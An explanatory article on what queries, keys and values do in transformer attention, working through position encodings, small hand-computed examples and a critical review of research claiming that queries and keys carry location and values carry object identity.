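# What queries, keys and values do in transformer attention, and how far they resemble the pathways of biological vision

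## How an attention layer uses queries, keys and values

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, for machine translation. Most large language models and many image-recognition systems now use it. Its central operation, attention, updates each part of the input with information from the other parts. The network computes three vectors for each part, called the query, key and value. The better one part's query matches another part's key, the more the second part's value contributes to the first part's update.

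Engineers fix the attention procedure in advance, but training determines what the numbers in the query, key and value vectors represent. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, have therefore asked whether the three vectors come to hold different kinds of information. Some work on image models reports that queries and keys hold location while values hold object identity. This resembles a classic account of primate vision, in which one route through the cortex serves recognition and another serves locating things or acting on them. *The neuroscience of transformers* (König and Negrello, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, counterparts for queries, keys and values within the layers of the cortex. Judging these claims requires knowing what an attention layer does with the three vectors.

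### From tokens to attention weights

A transformer takes its input as a series of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same network can classify images by cutting them into square patches and treating each patch as a token. This design is called the vision transformer (ViT). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, for instance, yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch is a list of 768 numbers, which a learned matrix turns into the token's starting vector.

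Every token keeps a vector of constant length through the whole network, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Write x for one token's running vector, laid out as a row. The attention layer multiplies it by three learned matrices, the projections:

q = xW_Q, k = xW_K, v = xW_V

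In self-attention, the kind relevant here, a token's query, key and value are all computed from the same vector x, so W_K and W_V can extract anything from the token that W_Q can. The original translation model also had layers that took queries from one sequence and keys and values from another.

Next the layer compares tokens. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It divides each of these scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key. Then it applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are all positive and sum to one. The output for the token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q,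 K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T/√d)V

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with 64 entries the scores typically range from about −8 to 8. The softmax of such scores puts nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training then stalls, because small changes to the projections no longer change the weights much.

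A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own W_Q, W_K and W_V. A single head produces one set of weights per token, so it averages over everything it draws on, whereas several heads can draw on different tokens by different criteria at once. The original transformer used vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. ViT-Base, the smallest of Dosovitskiy and colleagues' three models, uses vectors of 768 numbers and has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers.

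Another learned matrix, the output projection W_O, turns the heads' results into a vector as long as the running vector x, and the layer adds this vector to x. Textbooks describe this step as joining the results end to end and then multiplying by W_O. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of W_O and summing the products, so researchers can study a head on its own. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately and adds its result in the same way. The next attention layer computes new queries, keys and values from the updated vector.

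### Two ways of giving tokens a position

Nothing described so far encodes a token's position. If one shuffles the patches of an image, the attention formula returns the same outputs, shuffled in the same way. Queries, keys and values can contain location only if engineers supply it, and the two common ways of supplying it treat the three vectors differently.

The older method adds a position vector to each token before the first layer. The token's vector becomes x = c + p, where c depends on the patch's content and p on its position. Vaswani and colleagues built p from sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths, and found that learned vectors worked nearly as well. The original ViT learns its position vectors. At the start of training they contain no information about the two-dimensional layout of the patches, so the network has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours.

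Li (2026) shows in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that adding p splits the query into a content part and a position part: q = cW_Q + pW_Q. Keys and values split in the same way. The score between two tokens therefore has four parts, which compare content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. The value also has a position part, pW_V, which vanishes only if training shapes W_V to cancel it. In such a model, all three projections start with equal access to position, and any division of labour between them comes from training.

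*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed the newer way to encode position, rotary position embedding (RoPE). After computing the query and the key, the layer takes their entries two at a time, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. It adds no position information to the running vector. A query at position m turns by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, so their dot product depends on position only through the difference, (n − m)θ.

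Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) before rotation, and each step along the sequence turns them by 30 degrees. If their tokens are three steps apart, the two vectors are at right angles and the score is 0, whether the tokens are at positions 2 and 5 or at 12 and 15. The score is 0.87 at one step apart, −1 at six, and 1 again at twelve. Real heads use many pairs of coordinates that turn at different speeds. With the usual base setting of 10,000, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and the slowest pair in a head of 128 dimensions turns by about 0.0001 radian. The slow pairs hardly turn over a few hundred tokens, so their contribution to the score depends on content and almost not at all on distance.

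*RoFormer* lists as one benefit of rotary position encoding (RoPE) that the dependency between tokens decays as they get further apart. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* disputes that this is the main reason RoPE helps. Its study of Gemma 7B, a Google language model, found that the model had learned to use the rotations to build robust attention patterns based on position. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes, the network applies W_Q and W_K before the rotation, whereas an added position vector passes through them. Training can therefore shrink or discard an added position vector directly, but with RoPE it can only choose which fast- or slow-rotating pairs of coordinates to put content in.

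RoPE normally leaves the values unrotated. The code in *rotary embeddings*, an explanatory post by the research group EleutherAI, rotates only the query and key, and *Translution* (2025) likewise computes the value as a plain projection. Li's reasoning is that position mainly affects which tokens the layer draws on, while what it collects from them is still content. Engineers have therefore already built into RoPE models part of the split that interpretability researchers look for. Finding location in the queries and keys of such a model is weaker evidence about the effects of training than the same finding in a model with added position vectors. The values in a RoPE model can still carry location, because one layer's output depends on distances between tokens, and the next layer computes its values from a running vector that includes that output.

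Both methods are in use. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as a core component of transformers for language, images and 3D data. For images, RoPE can rotate half of the entries in each query and key by row and the other half by column. Another scheme, designed by Shaw and colleagues in 2018, adds a learned vector for relative distance to the keys and can add one to the values as well. Transformers therefore don't have to keep position out of the values.

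Some recent language models go further and reserve separate dimensions for position. Li, in a survey written with the help of OpenAI's Codex, reports that GLM-5 rotates 64 dimensions of its queries and keys and leaves 192 unrotated, while the first LongCat-Flash rotates 64 and leaves 128 unrotated. The designers of these models evidently expect much of the matching between queries and keys to depend on content. Kimi K3 has no explicit position code in its standard attention layers and relies on layers of another kind for information about order.

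### Three patches worked by hand

A small example with three patches shows how much the formula leaves unspecified. Three numbers describe each patch: whether it shows a cat, whether it shows a car, and its horizontal position (−1 for left, 1 for right).

A = (1, 0, −1), a cat on the left
B = (0, 1, −1), a car on the left
C = (1, 0, 1), a cat on the right

This is a simplified version of the added-vector scheme, in which the first two numbers hold content and the third holds position. In a real model, content and position are spread over the same hundreds of numbers. We want to compute what one head adds to patch A.

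Suppose W_Q and W_K keep only the third number, which gives a patch's place. The query of A is −1, and the keys of A, B and C are −1, −1 and 1. Multiplying the query by each key gives scores of 1, 1 and −1. Here d is 1, so dividing by √d changes nothing. The exponentials of the scores are 2.72, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The output for A therefore comes mostly from the values of A and B, on the left side of the image, and very little from C, the other cat.

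If the same two matrices instead select only the first two numbers, the query of A is (1, 0), and the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The scores are 1, 0 and 1, which become 0.71, 0 and 0.71 after dividing by √2. The weights are about 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, so patch A now gives each cat patch about twice the weight of the other patch, regardless of where the cats are.

The head's output also depends on the values. If W_V extracts identity, the values of the three patches are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Weights based on place then give 0.47 × (1, 0) + 0.47 × (0, 1) + 0.06 × (1, 0), or about (0.53, 0.47), a nearly even mixture of cat and car. Weights based on identity give (0.80, 0.20), which is mostly cat. If W_V extracts place, the values are −1, −1 and 1, and the output is an average location, which is −0.87 with the weights based on place and −0.20 with the weights based on identity.

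| | Values read identity (cat, car) | Values read place |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys read place | (0.53, 0.47) | −0.87 |
| Queries and keys read identity | (0.80, 0.20) | −0.20 |

If W_O puts each result back in the slots it came from, patch A changes from (1, 0, −1) to (1.53, 0.47, −1) in the top left case and to (1, 0, −1.20) in the bottom right case. Two heads could also run side by side, one matching by place and the other by identity. If both used identity values, their contributions would add up and A would become (2.33, 0.67, −1).

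The formula also works when queries and keys encode different features, such as identity and location. Suppose W_Q selects the cat number and W_K selects the place number. The query of A is then 1, the keys are −1, −1 and 1, and the weights are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. A patch that shows a cat now draws mostly on the right side of the image.

### What the formula fixes and what it leaves to training

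All of these settings use the same equation. The query and key affect the result only by setting the weights, and the value affects it only by supplying what the weights mix. These computational roles are the same in every transformer, trained or untrained. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a separation between which tokens a head moves information from and what information it moves. The information carried depends on the numbers in the matrices rather than on the equation. Those numbers determine whether the weights depend on position or on content such as cats, and whether the head delivers a category or a coordinate.

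Queries and keys determine which tokens a head draws from, and values determine what it gets from them. Describing the first role as "where" the head draws from can make it sound as if queries and keys must use spatial information, but a head can pick its tokens entirely by content, as the second set of weights does.

It is also hard to tell from the weights whether patches were matched by place or by identity. The example separates the two only because A is on the same side of the image as a car and in the same category as a patch on the other side. If all the cats had been on the left and all the cars on the right, both kinds of matching would have favoured the same patches, and no one could have told from the weights which was at work. This overlap is common in photographs, since neighbouring patches often belong to the same object.

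Training can also produce queries and keys that combine content with position. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a network with one layer, one head and vectors of two numbers, so that they could plot everything inside it on a flat page. The input was a string of numbers from 0 to 10 and plus signs, and after each plus sign the network had to produce the most recent even number. Over 20,000 training steps, its error on those outputs fell from about 90% to nearly zero. In the trained network, the queries of the plus signs lie near the keys of even numbers and far from the keys of odd ones, and the added position vectors favour the latest even number over earlier ones. The values carry the number itself. The task requires both category and position, and a network this small is weak evidence about large ones, but it shows that a head can work well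 without separating location and content into different components.

Chedid (2026) observes in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* that a network's training procedure is explicit but does not fully explain which internal representations emerge. Researchers have to examine trained models to find out.

Researchers have given three accounts of what queries, keys and values carry after training. Some hold that the components themselves specialise, with location in queries and keys and identity in values. Others find the specialisation in individual heads and in matched directions that appear only when the projections are multiplied together, so they think the question should be asked about those heads and directions rather than about the keys as a whole. A third group holds that the three projections largely duplicate one another and that a model can do nearly as well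 with fewer.

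## The view that queries and keys carry location and values carry identity

Zhang, Yunis and Maire (2023), in *Deciphering 'What' and 'Where' Visual Pathways from Spectral Clustering*, made the most detailed case that queries, keys and values specialise. They examined Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that generates images from text. They concluded that its queries and keys direct information according to where image patches lie, while its values build up a representation of what the patches show. They took the labels "what" and "where" from neuroscience, but left open whether the finding is relevant to biological vision.

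As evidence, they grouped patches by how well one patch's query matched another's key, and the groups mostly followed location. When they instead grouped them by how similar the patches' values were, the groups mostly followed category.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Researchers can also use it to analyse a photograph by adding some noise, running the network once and recording the vectors it computes. The network shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. It has 16 self-attention layers with eight heads each, on grids from 64 by 64 cells down to 8 by 8. Each cell is a token and corresponds to a patch of the image.

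Engineers did not build a split between location and identity into Stable Diffusion. Meng, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not All Diffusion Model Activations Have Been Evaluated as Discriminative Features* that the attention layers of such networks use no position encoding, perhaps because other parts of the network supply enough spatial cues. Any location information in the queries and keys must therefore come from the running vector, which W_V also reads. So finding a split in Stable Diffusion would be better evidence about the effects of training than finding one in a model with RoPE, which rotates only queries and keys.

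### How spectral clustering finds groups

Spectral clustering groups items using only a table of how similar each pair is. This table is the affinity matrix A, whose entry A_ij is the similarity of patches i and j. The matrix defines a graph in which the patches are points and more similar patches have stronger links. The method aims to cut this graph into groups of reasonable size while breaking only weak links.

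Trying every possible cut would take far too long. The method instead gives each patch a number, chosen so that strongly linked patches get similar numbers. The best sets of numbers are solutions of the equation

(D − A)x = λDx

where x lists one number per patch, and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each patch's total affinity. The smallest λ is 0, and it belongs to a useless solution in which every patch has the same number. The solutions with the next-smallest values of λ reveal the groups.

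Suppose there are four patches. Patches 1 and 2 have an affinity of 0.9, as do patches 3 and 4. All other pairs have an affinity of 0.1, and each patch has an affinity of 1 with itself, so each patch's affinities sum to 2.1. The numbers (1, 1, −1, −1) solve the equation with λ = 0.19, while (1, −1, 1, −1) solve it with λ = 0.95. The solution with the lower value groups patch 1 with 2 and patch 3 with 4, which are the pairs with high affinity.

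Real images need several numbers per patch. A second procedure, K-means, groups the patches by these numbers. It places K centres, then repeatedly assigns each patch to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its patches until the groups stop changing.

The groups depend entirely on the affinity matrix. The same photographs can form groups by colour, place or category, depending on which similarities the matrix contains. Zhang and colleagues made use of this by building the matrix from different internal vectors and looking at which groups resulted.

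### One set of features for many layers

Earlier researchers had applied spectral clustering to the last layer of DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. Zhang and colleagues wanted to use layers throughout the network, so that they didn't have to guess where the relevant information was. For a single image, they built one matrix per head from the queries and keys:

A = exp(QK^T/√d)

This is the softmax of the attention formula before the division by the total. Spectral clustering does that division through D, which gives the table of attention weights. The links in this graph are therefore the routes along which the network moves information between patches.

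Combining the matrices of all layers into one large matrix would make the equation too expensive to solve. The researchers instead looked for a single table of features, X, with one row per patch, that fits all the matrices as well as possible on average. They started from this problem:

maximise the average over all matrices A of X^T D^−1 A X, subject to X^T X = I

For each layer, they resized X to the layer's grid. If X has a single column x, the product D^−1 A x replaces each patch's number with a weighted average of those of the patches linked to it. Multiplying by x then measures how well these averages agree with the original numbers. In the four-patch example, with both lists scaled to length one, (1, 1, −1, −1) scores 0.81 and (1, −1, 1, −1) scores 0.05. The condition X^T X = I keeps the columns from all converging on the same solution.

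In practice, the researchers replaced the condition with a penalty and capped the score at 1 for numerical stability. They started with random numbers in X and improved them by gradient descent, which makes small, repeated corrections. The penalty did not make the columns fully independent, so the researchers rotated them into independent directions before running K-means.

They first tested the method on single photographs from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 labelled object classes. They gave each region the label it overlapped most and computed the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each category, this score divides the overlap between the predicted and labelled regions by the total area they cover, then averages the results across categories. Stable Diffusion's regions scored 82 out of 100. The method also worked on DINO (78), on CLIP, which learns to match images with captions (78), and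 on MAE, which learns to fill in missing patches (74). Because the labelling step uses the correct labels, these scores measure how well the regions follow object outlines, so they are not comparable with the lower scores below.

All of these regions come from queries and keys, so matching within one photograph follows objects closely. *Diffuse, Attend, and Segment* (2023), which also uses Stable Diffusion's self-attention to segment images, reports that the attention maps tend to pick out groups of objects that look alike. But neighbouring patches often belong to the same object, so it is hard to tell from a single photograph whether patches match by content or by place.

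### Comparing patches across photographs

Two cars in different photographs share a category even if one is on the left and the other on the right, while a car and a tree on the left of their photographs share a location but not a category. Zhang and colleagues therefore put patches from many photographs into one graph. They compared the queries in each image with the keys in every other, which the network itself never does, and scaled all vectors to length one because vector lengths are hard to compare across images.

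For the second graph, they compared values with values in the same way, purely as a research tool. The network doesn't compare values with each other, even within one image, because attention only averages them.

A graph of all patches in a dataset would be too large, so they worked with batches of 160 images. For each patch, they kept only the ten strongest links within its own image and the ten strongest to other images. They used seven of the 16 attention layers, one from the middle of the network and the first six from the half that enlarges the image. In each layer, they joined the vectors of the eight heads end to end, and they gave X 50 columns.

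The two graphs produced different features. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed from a car, the query-key graph separated buildings, cars, trees and people on the left from those on the right. On COCO, a more varied collection of everyday photographs, its first features separated ground, subject, background and sky, and the next ones separated the tops of objects from their bottoms. The value graph first separated trees, ground and sky on COCO, and then grouped people, animals and vehicles. Ground and sky appear in both descriptions because they are categories that also have a usual place in the picture, so the researchers measured category and location separately.

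### The test for category

For the first test, they sorted the patches of COCO-Stuff-27, a version of COCO with 27 broad categories, into 27 clusters without using the category labels. They then paired the clusters with categories and computed mIoU. With greedy matching, which picks the best available pairing at each step, the value graph scored 25.4 and the query-key graph 12.4.

K-means applied directly to Stable Diffusion's most category-like features scored 9.2, compared with 13.7 for DINO's final features. The strongest features in this comparison came from STEGO, a system built on DINO to segment images without labels, and scored 26.6. The value graph nearly matched these features designed for the task, even though Stable Diffusion was trained to generate pictures. This is strong evidence that similarity between values reflects category.

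| Test | Query-key graph | Value graph | DINO features | STEGO features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category, COCO-Stuff-27, greedy matching (mIoU) | 12.4 | 25.4 | 13.7 | 26.6 |
| Category, COCO-Stuff-27, Hungarian matching (mIoU) | 10.9 | 23.2 | 13.0 | 24.0 |
| Category, Cityscapes, greedy matching (mIoU) | 10.9 | 16.2 | 13.3 | 15.8 |
| Category, Cityscapes, Hungarian matching (mIoU) | 9.7 | 11.4 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
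| Coordinate error (lower is better) | 19.5 | 43.1 | 3.2 | 42.4 |
| Category and side of the image (mIoU) | 10.1 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

The gap varies a good deal. With Hungarian matching, which finds the best overall one-to-one pairing of clusters and categories, the value graph leads on Cityscapes by only 11.4 to 9.7. Street scenes have a fairly fixed layout, with road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so groups by location may overlap more with groups by category than on COCO.

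The query-key graph also contains some information about category. It scores 12.4 on COCO-Stuff-27, above the 9.2 for Stable Diffusion's own features and not far below DINO's 13.7. Part of its lead over Stable Diffusion's features may come from the clustering method, which uses seven layers and links between images, whereas the baseline runs K-means on the features of one layer. Still, Zhang and colleagues describe the query-key graph as holding far less semantic information than the value graph, which implies that it holds some.

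### The two tests for location

To measure how much information about location the features carry, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a property from a weighted sum of features. The probe predicted each patch's horizontal and vertical position on a 32 by 32 grid. They trained it on 80% of the patches and tested it on the rest. The mean squared error on the test patches was 19.5 for features from the query-key graph and 43.1 for features from the value graph.

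The paper doesn't give the unit, but the figures are consistent with squared grid cells, averaged over the two coordinates. In that unit, a probe that always guessed the middle of the grid would have an error of about 85. If that is the unit, the query-key features locate a patch to within about 4.4 cells along each axis, and the value features to within about 6.6.

The baseline that used features from DINO's last layer had a coordinate error of only 3.2, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to DINO's added position vectors. A network can thus keep precise location in the general-purpose vectors of its last layer, so a low coordinate error isn't by itself evidence of a special pathway for location.

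The other informative baseline is the true category label of each patch, which gave an error of 72.0. Category alone gives a little information about position, since sky is usually at the top. The value graph's error was much lower, at 43.1, which doesn't support the paper's claim that this graph groups pixels only by semantic similarity and removes spatial information. If the unit is squared grid cells, the value features account for about half of the variation in position. Some of this may come from appearance rather than from a code for location. For example, road close to the camera looks different from road far away, but the 27 category labels don't distinguish the two. STEGO's features, which are used to group pixels by category, gave almost the same error (42.4), but they derive from DINO's, so they may also contain some information about location.

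The second test combined location with category. The researchers split each category's regions into left and right groups by their position in the image, and discarded small regions and those near the centre. A cluster had to match, for example, the cars on the left. The query-key graph scored 10.1, the value graph 5.1, DINO 6.0 and STEGO 6.9.

A purely semantic grouping has to do badly here. If one cluster contains all the cars and half of them are on each side, its overlap with the cars on the left can't exceed 50%. A purely spatial grouping would also do badly, because a cluster for the left side would mix cars with trees and buildings. The query-key graph did better, which suggests that its features combine location with category. This agrees with the images where it separated cars on the left from cars on the right. The result supports the claim that queries and keys carry location,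 but counts against the idea that they carry only location.

### Why training might produce a split

Zhang and colleagues found the result somewhat surprising, because nothing forces the projections to divide information so neatly. They suggest that training produces the split because the attention formula already gives queries and keys a different role from values. Keeping spatial information in the queries and keys and semantic information in the values would be "a convenient solution for taking advantage of this computational structure".

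The idea is plausible for a model that removes noise, because neighbouring patches tend to show similar things and averaging over them can reduce the noise. People who edit images with the model also associate self-attention with layout. *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (2024) says that the self-attention weights can affect the spatial layout and shape of what the model generates, but that the meaning of the attention maps remains unclear.

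But the attention formula makes it just as useful for a network to match patches by content. In the earlier three-patch example, weights based on place gave the cat patch an almost even mixture of cat and car, whereas weights based on identity gave it mostly cat. A network that needs clean category information would therefore do better to draw on patches of the same category. Since attention is compatible with either outcome, Zhang and colleagues could have supported their explanation only by training networks under different conditions and observing when the split appears, but they only analysed a finished model.

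The researchers also describe the queries and keys as working by "spatial proximity", but their tests don't directly measure how close two patches of a picture are to each other. The coordinate probe and the left-right test concern a patch's absolute place in the frame. If queries and keys both encode absolute place, nearby patches can easily match, but the researchers did not report the distances between patches that attend to each other.

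### Comparing two kinds of vector with one

A more serious weakness of the design is that the query-key graph compares two different kinds of vector, while the value graph compares values with each other. Patches with the same content have similar values, so a value graph naturally links similar patches. Queries and keys come from different matrices, so a query can match the keys of patches unlike its own.

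In a hypothetical head where every cat patch attends to cars and every car patch attends to cats, the queries of cats and the keys of cars could both be (1, 0), and the queries of cars and the keys of cats could both be (0, 1). These vectors specify category and contain no information about location. Yet the query-key graph links every cat to every car and no cat to another cat, so clustering it would not separate cats from cars, and the graph would get a poor score for category.

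A fair comparison would add a graph that matches queries with queries and another that matches keys with keys. Zhang and colleagues report neither in the paper or its appendices. The doctoral dissertation *On the Symbiosis of Generative Modeling and Representation Learning* (Zhang, 2025) restates the conclusion in the same words, and its table of contents lists the same experiments and no new controls.

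The missing controls matter most for the claim that queries and keys carry little identity, because matches between unlike patches can hide information and could partly explain the low score of 12.4. They matter less for the claim that queries and keys carry location, because such matches can't easily produce coordinate predictions with less than half the error of the value graph.

The value graph has a related problem, because the researchers probed the features in X, which come out of the clustering, and not the values themselves. Clustering keeps what dominates the similarities and tends to discard the rest. Suppose that a cat on the left has the value (3, 0, −1), a cat on the right (3, 0, 1) and a car on the left (0, 3, −1). After scaling each value to length one, the similarity is 0.8 between the two cats and 0.1 between the cat and the car on the left. A value graph would group the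 cats together and largely lose the third number, even though that number separates left from right without error in the values themselves. Similarity between values also depends on the basis, meaning the coordinates in which the network happens to express them.

### Evidence from related diffusion models

Meng and colleagues provide an independent check, although their aim was the practical one of finding which internal vectors of a diffusion model are most useful for tasks such as segmentation. They displayed the queries and keys of SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, as separate coloured images. Each image shows how similar queries are to queries, or keys to keys, so the images are an informal substitute for the missing controls. In one example, a patch on a horse's neck resembled the background to its left more than it resembled the neck above it.

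This agrees with the finding that queries and keys carry location. However, the effect was weaker than in vision transformers with position vectors, and it faded quickly in deeper layers. Meng and colleagues noted that much semantic information remained even where the effect was visible.

SDXL also has cross-attention layers, in which patches supply the queries and the words of the text prompt supply the keys. The queries in these layers showed no perceptible location information, even in the first block. Words have no position in the image, so location would do little to help match them. A query's contents thus seem to depend on the keys it is matched against, which makes "queries carry location" too general even within one network.

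Meng and colleagues also measured how much a trained classifier could read from individual vectors. Using Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the version that Zhang and colleagues studied, they trained small networks on only 30 labelled images to label each pixel in images of horses. The queries of one late self-attention layer gave an mIoU of 45.4 and its keys 45.7, compared with 45.3 for the output of the whole transformer block containing that layer. On a harder set of bedroom scenes, the scores were 32.5, 32.7 and 32.2, in the same order.

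The queries and keys in that layer therefore held about as much usable information about what the pixels show as the block's output did. Judging by its place in the network, the layer corresponds to the last of the seven that Zhang and colleagues used. The two results are compatible, because a trained classifier can find information that contributes little to the match between queries and keys. But they suggest that the query-key graph's low score for category underestimates how much information about identity the queries and keys contain.

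The layer may not be typical. Meng and colleagues had excluded most other self-attention queries and keys before this comparison, on the grounds that their focus on location made them worse for segmentation. They made an exception for layers near the end of the network, where this focus helped to suppress noise.

The two studies are harder to reconcile on values. Meng and colleagues described the values in self-attention as "severely noisy" and left them out of their measurements, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that the value graph scored higher for category than the query-key graph in every comparison. Zhang and colleagues' clustering may average out the noise because it combines seven layers and many images, while a picture of one layer's values shows all of it. No one has tested this explanation. Because Meng and colleagues didn't score the values, their study can't show whether values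 hold more about identity than queries and keys do.

### One model, seven layers and merged heads

Zhang and colleagues compared query-key and value graphs only in Stable Diffusion 1.4, though they present the split as an insight into large vision models in general. They applied their clustering method to CLIP, DINO and MAE on single images only, and built no value graphs for those models. In the tests across photographs, they used DINO's final features only as a baseline.

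One experiment in an appendix does use the values of another model. The researchers divided images into regions with CLIP's queries and keys, averaged the values of CLIP's last attention layer over each region, and compared the averages with CLIP's representations of class names. This gave an mIoU of 50 on PASCAL VOC, against 25 for MaskCLIP, an earlier method that also classifies patches with CLIP's last layer. Values in that layer clearly carry information about category. This is expected, because CLIP is trained to produce an output that matches text, and the last layer directly shapes that output. The researchers did not try queries or keys in place of the values.

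The seven layers exclude the first half of the network, which shrinks the image, and all layers on the finest grid, which would have needed too much memory. The choice of layers affected results on single images. In a test with 200 photographs, regions from the first four layers scored 66 and those from the last six scored 80. The balance between location and category may also vary with depth, especially since Meng and colleagues saw location fade in deeper layers.

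Joining the heads end to end can also hide differences between them, because the dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the individual heads' dot products. If seven heads match patches by place and one matches them by category, the combined graph will mostly reflect place. Zhang and colleagues tried sampling heads separately but preferred joined vectors because they gave better results. That is a good reason if the goal is segmentation, but it means their figures describe a layer's queries and keys as a whole. Later work has found individual heads that match patches mainly by content.

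## The view that roles belong to heads and matched directions

Zhang and colleagues asked what the queries, keys and values of whole layers have in common. Other researchers look for specialisation in individual heads and matched directions, because a transformer always uses queries together with keys, and values together with the output projection that follows.

### Two circuits in every head

Elhage and colleagues made the algebraic case for this view. If one substitutes q = xW_Q and k = xW_K into the score between tokens i and j, leaving out the division by √d, the result is

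q_i k_j^T = x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T

The two projections affect the score only through their product. The same holds for the values. If a_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, the head adds the following to token i's running vector:

Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V W_O

W_O is the head's own slice of the output projection, and it too appears only in a product. The query-key circuit, W_Q W_K^T, determines which tokens attend to which. The value-output circuit, W_V W_O, determines what an attended token contributes. One can therefore compute the attention weights, as Elhage and colleagues put it, "without referring to keys and queries".

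Engineers keep the query and key projections separate to save computation. In one head of ViT-Base, W_Q and W_K have 49,152 numbers each, while their product would have 589,824. Because each query and key has only 64 numbers, the head can compare tokens along at most 64 independent directions, fewer than a matrix of the product's size would otherwise allow.

Elhage and colleagues found a characteristic mistake in small language models that shows the two circuits working separately. Suppose a head attends from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep", and helps the model write "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Because the head's contribution depends only on the word it attends to, it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely after either preposition. The model therefore also becomes more likely to write "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

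### One head, many possible vectors

Since only the products matter, many different sets of queries, keys and values can give a head the same behavior. This conclusion follows from the formulas of Elhage and colleagues, who state a weaker point. They say that queries, keys and values have no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture ties a feature to a particular entry of the vector.

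Take any invertible matrix M with d rows and d columns, and write M^−T for the transpose of its inverse. Replace W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K M^−T. The query-key circuit becomes

(W_Q M)(W_K M^−T)^T = W_Q M M^−1 W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T

and every score stays the same. Then replace W_V by W_V M and W_O by M^−1 W_O:

(W_V M)(M^−1 W_O) = W_V W_O

Every output stays the same too, although the queries, keys and values have all changed.

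Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) relied on a simple case of this in *AttentionViz*. To plot queries and keys together, they multiplied all of a head's queries by a constant and divided all its keys by the same constant, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. They also shifted all the keys by one fixed vector. This changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change.

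Such a replacement can change how similar two values are. Suppose two patches have the values (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is 0.71. Now let M = diag(1, 3), which triples the second entry and leaves the first alone. The values become (1, 0) and (1, 3), and their cosine drops to 0.32. The new W_O divides the second entry by three, so the layer's output doesn't change, but a value graph built from this version of the network would have a much weaker link between the two patches.

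The query-key graph has the same problem when it covers several photographs. Within one photograph, Zhang and colleagues used the raw dot product, which M cannot change. Across photographs, they first scaled every vector to length one, which turns the dot product into the cosine, and M can change the cosine. If a query and a key are both (1, 1), their dot product is 2 and their cosine is 1. After the replacement, the query is (1, 3) and the key is (1, 1/3), so the dot product is still 2 but the cosine is 0.6.

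A linear probe avoids this difficulty. If one probe can read location from the original keys, another can read it equally well from the transformed keys, because it can undo M. So whether a head's keys contain location has a definite answer. But the head may not use what the probe finds. Suppose W_Q produces the pair (cat, 0) and W_K produces (cat, place). A probe will read place from the keys without error, yet each score depends only on the cat numbers. Place drops out of the product W_Q W_K^T, which is a good reason to study the product.

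Researchers who search for features automatically have run into the same obstacle. Sparse dictionary learning breaks a network's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Applying it to queries and keys separately could reveal something about the concepts a layer uses. But *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this would not explain how query features interact with key features.

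### Training may narrow the choice

The argument from M concerns what the architecture permits, but training may still favour some of the equivalent versions. A plausible reason is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights that engineers commonly use when training transformers. Two versions of a head that compute the same thing can have different penalties.

In the example with M = diag(1, 3), suppose the second column of W_V and the second row of W_O both start with a squared length of 1. M triples the column and divides the row by three, so the squared lengths become 9 and 1/9. Their combined penalty rises from 2 to about 9.1, and weight decay would push the network back toward the original scaling.

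More generally, the penalty for a given product is smallest when its two factors are balanced, which for queries and keys means W_Q^T W_Q = W_K^T W_K. If the head uses all its d directions, only rotations and reflections preserve this balance, and they also preserve every length and angle. Cosines between values would then be a definite property of the trained head. This reply is also a derivation, and it describes the state that weight decay favours. Training may stop before reaching that state, or the optimiser may reach it only roughly.

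Yeh and colleagues found that in some models, such as GPT-2, the average query can differ greatly in length from the average key. This doesn't prove imbalance, because the lengths also depend on which running vectors the projections receive, but it suggests caution about cosines between queries and keys. Anyone with a model's weights could test the balance of the values directly by comparing W_V^T W_V with W_O W_O^T in each head.

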